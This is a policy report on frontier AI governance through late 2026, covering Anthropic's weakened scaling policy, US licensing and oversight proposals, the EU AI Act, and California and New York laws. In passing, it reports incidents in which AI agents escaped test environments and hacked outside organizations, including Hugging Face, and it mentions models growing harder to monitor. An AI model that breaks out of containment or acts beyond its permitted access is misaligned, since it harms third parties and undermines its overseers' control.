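The most prominent weakening of this kind came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy, although the company explained the change at length. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omitted that commitment.

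In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe what else Anthropic dropped. The company no longer set out the safeguards it would need two levels ahead. It turned its own commitment to protect its model weights from theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, at which it had promised to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, was much higher. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

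Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them anyway. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates, and says the goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main argument for revising its policy was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while less careful developers continued, it argued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do leading safety research. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would be ready to impose the same safeguards on everyone by the time models became very dangerous, but they were not. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and the ambiguous tests gave Anthropic only weak evidence to persuade anyone. Some of the protections in the old policy might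 also have been impossible for a private company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report on model security, which concluded that defending weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic's policy also gave the company a reason to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to take very expensive measures or pause. This could have encouraged the company to understate the dangers the policy was meant to reveal.

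Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, pointed out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it, though he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. The original policy had a narrow exception that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception to cover a competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. METR had recommended roughly this sort of exception in 2023, but only for a company that had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and that said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

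Critics answered that the promise had been useful even with an exception. It made releasing a model without adequate safeguards embarrassing, and governments would have had reason to believe the warning sent by an actual pause, because pausing would have hurt Anthropic. Other companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now feel free to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund added that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds its competitors. They also blamed the company for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Still, they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep, and they valued the new reports.

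Their preference is reasonable, but the change made it harder to hold Anthropic to account. Under the old policy, an outsider could accuse the company of breaking its word if it trained a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Now the company can state in a published report that the risk is high, explain that its competitors are no better, get approval from its board and the trust that oversees its mission, and carry on without breaking any commitment.

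Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. It applies if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The first condition will rarely hold. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second requires strong evidence about what competitors do in private.

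### The policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 but did not restore the old promise. Version 3.1 stated that the company might consider a pause even where no commitment required one. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also let the company limit access to the complete text to as few as 200 employees, when previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

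Two of the revisions, versions 3.1 and 3.4, concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress that is twice as fast as normal, plausibly because of automation, and on course to accelerate further. Doubling the rate of progress is harder than making each researcher twice as productive.

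Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which examined an unredacted copy, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Honest people can easily disagree over a difference that small, which illustrates why Anthropic found fixed thresholds so hard to use.

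On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that the public cannot check the forecasts because Anthropic did not publish them.

Acting on expectations is more cautious than waiting for proof, and a company that feared a forced pause might not have done it. This is some evidence for Anthropic's argument about incentives. But the declaration also had milder consequences than it might once have had. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, more thorough checks on its models' behavior, outside review of its reports, and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of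 sabotage. Anthropic had already finished one planned measure, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so in October, almost three months early.

Nothing in the plan requires Anthropic to stop. On 30 November, while calling for the whole industry to slow down, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company was thus willing to slow down without a rule forcing it to, but it had published no standard for others to judge whether six weeks was enough.

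## US licensing proposals and the Biden executive order

Anthropic could decide how long its delay would last because no American law required it to get permission before training or releasing a model. In 2023 Altman and several senators wanted such a law. Congress did not pass one, and Biden instead ordered developers to tell the government what they were doing. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, and by mid-2026 his officials were deciding who could use the newest models.

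### What a licence would have required

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license models above some level of capability. To keep a licence, a company would have had to meet the agency's safety standards, and independent experts would have checked its test results against set pass marks. Altman wanted to exempt start-ups and open-source projects working below the capability threshold.

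On 8 September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired that hearing, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, published an outline for a law. An independent oversight body would license sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. The outline would also let people sue over harm and deny AI companies the immunity that websites have for what their users post.

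The outline was broader than Altman's plan, since a modest facial-recognition system could have needed a licence. It was also less specific about danger, because most of its conditions concerned how a company ran its safety work, and it named no AI capability that would require the licensing body to refuse a licence.

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it, so the developer loses out if the agency is slow or unsure. If the agency instead has the power to block releases, the developer can release the model unless an official finds a reason to stop it in time. Most later proposals in Congress relied on a power to block.

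### The objections

Critics most often objected that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both supported licensing in 2023, could afford lawyers and testing teams that a new competitor could not. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer.

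Supporters replied that a high threshold would exempt small firms, and that anyone able to pay for a frontier training run could afford the paperwork. This reply works for start-ups but less well for a rich newcomer, who would first deal with the agency just as it was catching up. The suspicion that OpenAI backed licensing to shut out competitors looks weaker in hindsight, because the company soon dropped the idea. By 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for rules that would not slow companies down.

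Licensing also threatened open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or take them back, so a license that required either would amount to a ban. Opponents of licensing valued these models because outside researchers can study them and small companies can build on them. Supporters answered that models should be checked before release if the release cannot be undone. Both sides were right, and their dispute was over how dangerous the models were. In 2023 people could do little harm with most open models that they could not do with a search engine, which favored the opponents. The case for checking first gets stronger as open models improve, although an American agency could not stop a foreign developer from publishing one.

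The hardest objection to answer was that nobody could say what a model had to do to pass. AI testers had no measure comparable to a medicines regulator's count of how many patients recover, and a low score did not prove that a model was safe. Blumenthal and Hawley avoided the problem by proposing to license a company's procedures, but a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Much of the objection still holds. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds is further evidence of the problem.

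Critics in 2026 also worried that officials would abuse the power to refuse licenses. Platformer describes fears that the Trump administration would deny release to models it considered "woke", or use a license to extract favors. Anthropic's situation that spring made this easy to imagine. The administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. The administration also objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. A company in that position has reason to wonder whether one dispute influenced the other.

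### Why Congress passed nothing

The Blumenthal-Hawley outline never reached a vote. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. The following May, he and three colleagues published a bipartisan roadmap that left lawmaking to the committees and did not propose licensing. Biden's order may also have made legislation seem less urgent, since senators could wait to see how the order worked.

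More detailed proposals came too late. S.5616, a bill before the U.S. Congress in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill died when the session ended a few weeks later. The politics had also changed by then. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the period when OpenAI advocated licensing with a later one in which the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed state rules for frontier AI.

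Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in autumn 2025 with a bill that would have required developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Biometric Update reported that releasing a covered model without complying, even as open source, would cost at least $1 million a day. On licensing, the bill called only for a future plan with recommendations on "licensing requirements", based on evidence from the tests. Testing first made sense, given how little anyone had known in 2023 about what to measure, but this bill did not pass either.

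Opposition from industry and divisions in Congress would have made any AI law difficult to pass, but Kingdon's explanation still fits this case well. Senators were most willing to act when they had only an outline with no threshold, budget or test, and they had lost that willingness by the time they had a proper bill.

### What Biden's order required

Biden could not create a licensing system alone, so Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and demand information from it. The order applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to draw out dangerous behavior. Owners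 of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. Officials could not block a model's release based on these reports.

Agencies carried out a good deal of the order before Trump revoked it:

- By the end of January 2024 the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to collect reports from developers, and nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure.
- The National Science Foundation opened a pilot program that gave academic researchers computing power and data.
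- In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to add safeguards to uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety.
- In April the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences.
- In July the Commerce Department published guidance on the risks of generative AI, and a report that advised monitoring open models but not yet restricting them.
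- In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring reports every quarter, which it did not finish before Biden left office.

The compulsory reports, the part of the order closest to licensing, ended when Trump revoked it, and for more than a year he put nothing in their place. Several milder measures continued, including the testing institute, the voluntary guidance on generative AI, and the research pilot. Trump's budget office replaced the instructions to agencies in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Lawmakers used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations again in 2026.

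### The reversal of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its skill at hacking alarmed officials who had spent a year dismissing such warnings. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had until then dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws on it. By early May, the White House was discussing a working group of executives and officials, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Platformer. One plan under consideration was a formal government review of new models, perhaps similar to Britain's.

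On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by two members of Congress. Much of the order was about defending computer networks, and it included a clearinghouse where companies could coordinate their search for software flaws (Roll Call, 2026). The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, in a clause quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

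Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which led to a temporary suspension of both. Export controls usually restrict what a company sends abroad, but American rules can also treat giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that serves the public online cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign citizens, so a control meant for other countries can also keep a model from Americans.

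Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the secrecy in a letter of 18 June, asking what law the department had relied on, what tests it had run and what criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In July an OpenAI agent carried out a hack on its own. A House bill unveiled afterwards would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

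On 4 August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter of haphazard decisions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked which officials made the decisions and whether independent experts could take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework later that month but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Outsiders could not tell what the government was testing for or whether it treated companies alike.

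On 29 September the White House followed with another set of pledges, the "Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's commitments in July 2023, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

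Trump announced a task force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force began work in mid-October and told the laboratories to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

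The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some that it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

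These pledges are easier to check than the 2023 commitments because they have fixed dates. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditor's work is less certain, because the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Altman's 2023 plan also included independent audits, but an agency would have set the standards and could have revoked the licence of a company that failed to meet them.

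The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps since April amount to licensing in practice, and says that experts across the political spectrum agree. This is largely fair for the companies whose models the administration held back, since they needed its consent whatever the June order said. But under a licensing statute, the government would normally have to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and let companies appeal a refusal. Anthropic had to get permission in 2026 without any of these protections, and the public had no assurance that the government would apply the same test to the next model.

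### The three bills of late 2026

Members of Congress agreed more readily that they should act on AI than on how to do it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still reported little agreement on what action to take.

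John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was meanwhile negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would have let the government block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court. The main dispute was over who would test the models. Cruz had earlier cancelled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

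By early December there were three more developed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Lori Trahan (Democrat); Jay Obernolte (Republican) led the July version | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
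| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order (July version) | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| Licence for the model | No, but it must meet government standards | No | Yes, before release |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | House bill of July, since revised by Trahan | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |

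*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues for licensed private verifiers because the tests needed for AI models do not exist yet. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, says he hopes competition among them will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules would. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. They would need enough staff to examine every new model. Government testers are the better choice while there are so few companies, because a private verifier that depends on one of five customers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

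The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much protection a developer might get if the government could block its models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

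The same section would have made these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, as they may have done in June. A company with good lawyers might have preferred this law to the informal system it would have replaced.

The SAFE AI Act goes further in most respects. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions. The Act's weakness is that most provisions would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could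 issue emergency orders almost at once.

Only the MONITOR Act contains a true licence. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued for independent monitors inside the companies, and the bill adds a requirement for approval before release. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising the administration's existing practice. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December, so the bill has had little time to attract supporters.

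None of the three is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on its text when they published their outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced with support from both parties as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors of any bill it has not passed will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but the sponsors will still need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

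### Whether licensing failed or was delayed

The licensing proposals of 2023 failed. Congress never voted on them, their best-known supporter stopped promoting them, and the reporting system that Biden adopted instead lasted less than fifteen months. Another senator has introduced a bill that includes a licensing requirement, but that alone is weak grounds for calling the failure a delay.

A power to stop a dangerous model has better prospects. In 2023 it was part of the licensing plans and had little support outside them. By the end of 2026 all three bills included it, and it was part of the talks led by the Senate's Republican leader. The administration was already using something like it. Mythos's capabilities seem to have persuaded officials more than the warnings of 2023 did, since the same administration had mocked those warnings. The earlier work still mattered because it had left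 officials a testing center to turn to.

Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month and Trump signed it, most of its requirements would not take effect until the summer of 2028, more than five years after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing requirement.

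## Binding rules in the European Union, California and New York

While Congress debated its bills, the European Union and California introduced binding rules for the largest AI developers on severe risks from general-purpose AI. These rules were in force by December 2026, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires developers to get a licence.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

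The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and left most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In spring 2022, France proposed duties for general-purpose systems while chairing the Council, where governments negotiate EU laws. The Council agreed on its text on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Under this text, a general-purpose system that might be put to high-risk uses would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A developer could have avoided this by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. The Council was mainly worried that a flawed model would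 make hiring or medical software unsafe.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of foundation models to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's eventual use. That autumn, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council moved toward a two-tier system in which developers of the most capable models would have extra duties.

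In November, France, Germany and Italy nearly ended this plan. They argued that the danger came from how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than models. In place of binding duties, they proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They also wanted to protect European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which had lobbied against the rules. With weeks left to reach a deal, the dispute put the whole Act at risk. Leicht recalls that safety advocates, who mainly cared about the rules for general-purpose models, helped rescue the entire law. He thinks that working alongside campaigners whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right later hurt the safety advocates.

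The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding rules for general-purpose models but made them light for most developers. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes based on how much computation was used to train them. Without the 2023 surge, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose models, but as components of high-risk products. The surge's most plausible contribution was the set of duties aimed at the most powerful models.

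### What the Act and its code require

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of this. A developer whose model carries systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior
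- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The law does not specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is low enough, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is an accepted way for a company to show that it is obeying the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

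That chapter is much like a frontier safety framework overseen by a regulator. Signatories have to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and promises not to proceed if a model exceeds that limit. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards. It must normally bring in outside evaluators. After a serious incident, it has between two and fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

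The companies thus have much influence over the standard by which the AI Office judges them. But the code makes it harder for a company to leave its limits vague, as most did in their voluntary frameworks. It also gives an official the right to ask why a company chose a particular limit.

### The first enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office had few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 staff, about a third the size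 of the technical staff at Britain's AISI.

In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were planned before the surge, while the rules added during the surge took effect on time. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates and adds that by March only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement. One reason for the difference is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the systemic-risk rules affect a handful of mostly American ones.

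The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

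The office then faced a much harder case because of two accidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had also reached the internet during testing and broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post.

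Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

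On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined anyone under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

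The investigations may fail because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both accidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the accidents could still count as failures to assess risk. The Act's preamble offers some support for this view, since it calls for developers to manage systemic risks over a model's whole life. The argument is easier to make for a model already on sale than for an experimental one the company never released.

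### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have restrained companies more directly. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a state law could cover much of the industry without action by Congress.

The final bill required a developer, before training one of the largest models, to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

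The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. Following the safety plan would not have been a complete defense, because a court could have found the plan itself careless. Developers would also have been responsible for cheaply modified copies of their models. If a company published a model's weights and a stranger removed the safeguards, the company would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to guard against this. That duty would have been manageable for a company that sells access to a model on its own computers, but much harder for a developer of open models.

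OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules about national security. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would damage open models and academic research. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected. Many opponents shared the French and German view that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of the models, and some thought the catastrophes the bill addressed were too speculative to legislate about.

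The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic was critical at first. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. According to Leicht, companies outside the leading group and academics who favored open models mostly remained opposed despite the concessions.

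The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when small specialized models could also be dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection has some merit, since any threshold will miss some dangerous models, but it was probably not decisive, because the law Newsom signed a year later also selects models by their training computation.

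### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop rules for advanced AI. The group, led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court, published its final report in June 2025. The report treated the shortage of evidence as a problem the law could help solve, since companies knew far more about their models' dangers than governments did. The group recommended more public disclosure, incident reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns, and outside assessment, but it did not endorse any bill.

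Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he rewrote it around the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it, with redactions allowed |
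| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Security of the model | Protect it from theft and misuse | Describe the protections in the published plan |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must describe its use of outside evaluators |
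| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an authority if someone is in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Assess the model before using it for more than training or testing | Send the state regular summaries of the risks, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
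| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that produce information and dropped most of those that could stop a company from doing something. The final law also does not require outside audits, which the report had suggested and an earlier draft of the bill would have required from 2030.

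A company must follow its own plan, and the attorney general can ask a court to fine one that does not. But the law does little to stop a company from weakening its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its main sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

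Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after the sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in 2026, removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for most incident reports, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law. This may be the most important difference, because an agency with its own staff can examine what companies submit and write more detailed rules, while California relies mainly on its attorney general to notice problems.

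Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Three large states had now settled on roughly the same approach, which weakened the industry's complaint that it faced conflicting state laws.

### Attempts to override the states

The federal government spent much of this period trying to preempt state laws, meaning to replace or block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied the ban to broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

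Senators cared less about catastrophic risk than the vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, was mainly worried about children and musicians. She had briefly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, and when it collapsed even Cruz voted to remove the ban. Still, once senators had to vote, almost none defended a proposal to protect AI companies from state law with nothing in its place. Another attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defense bill, failed later that year.

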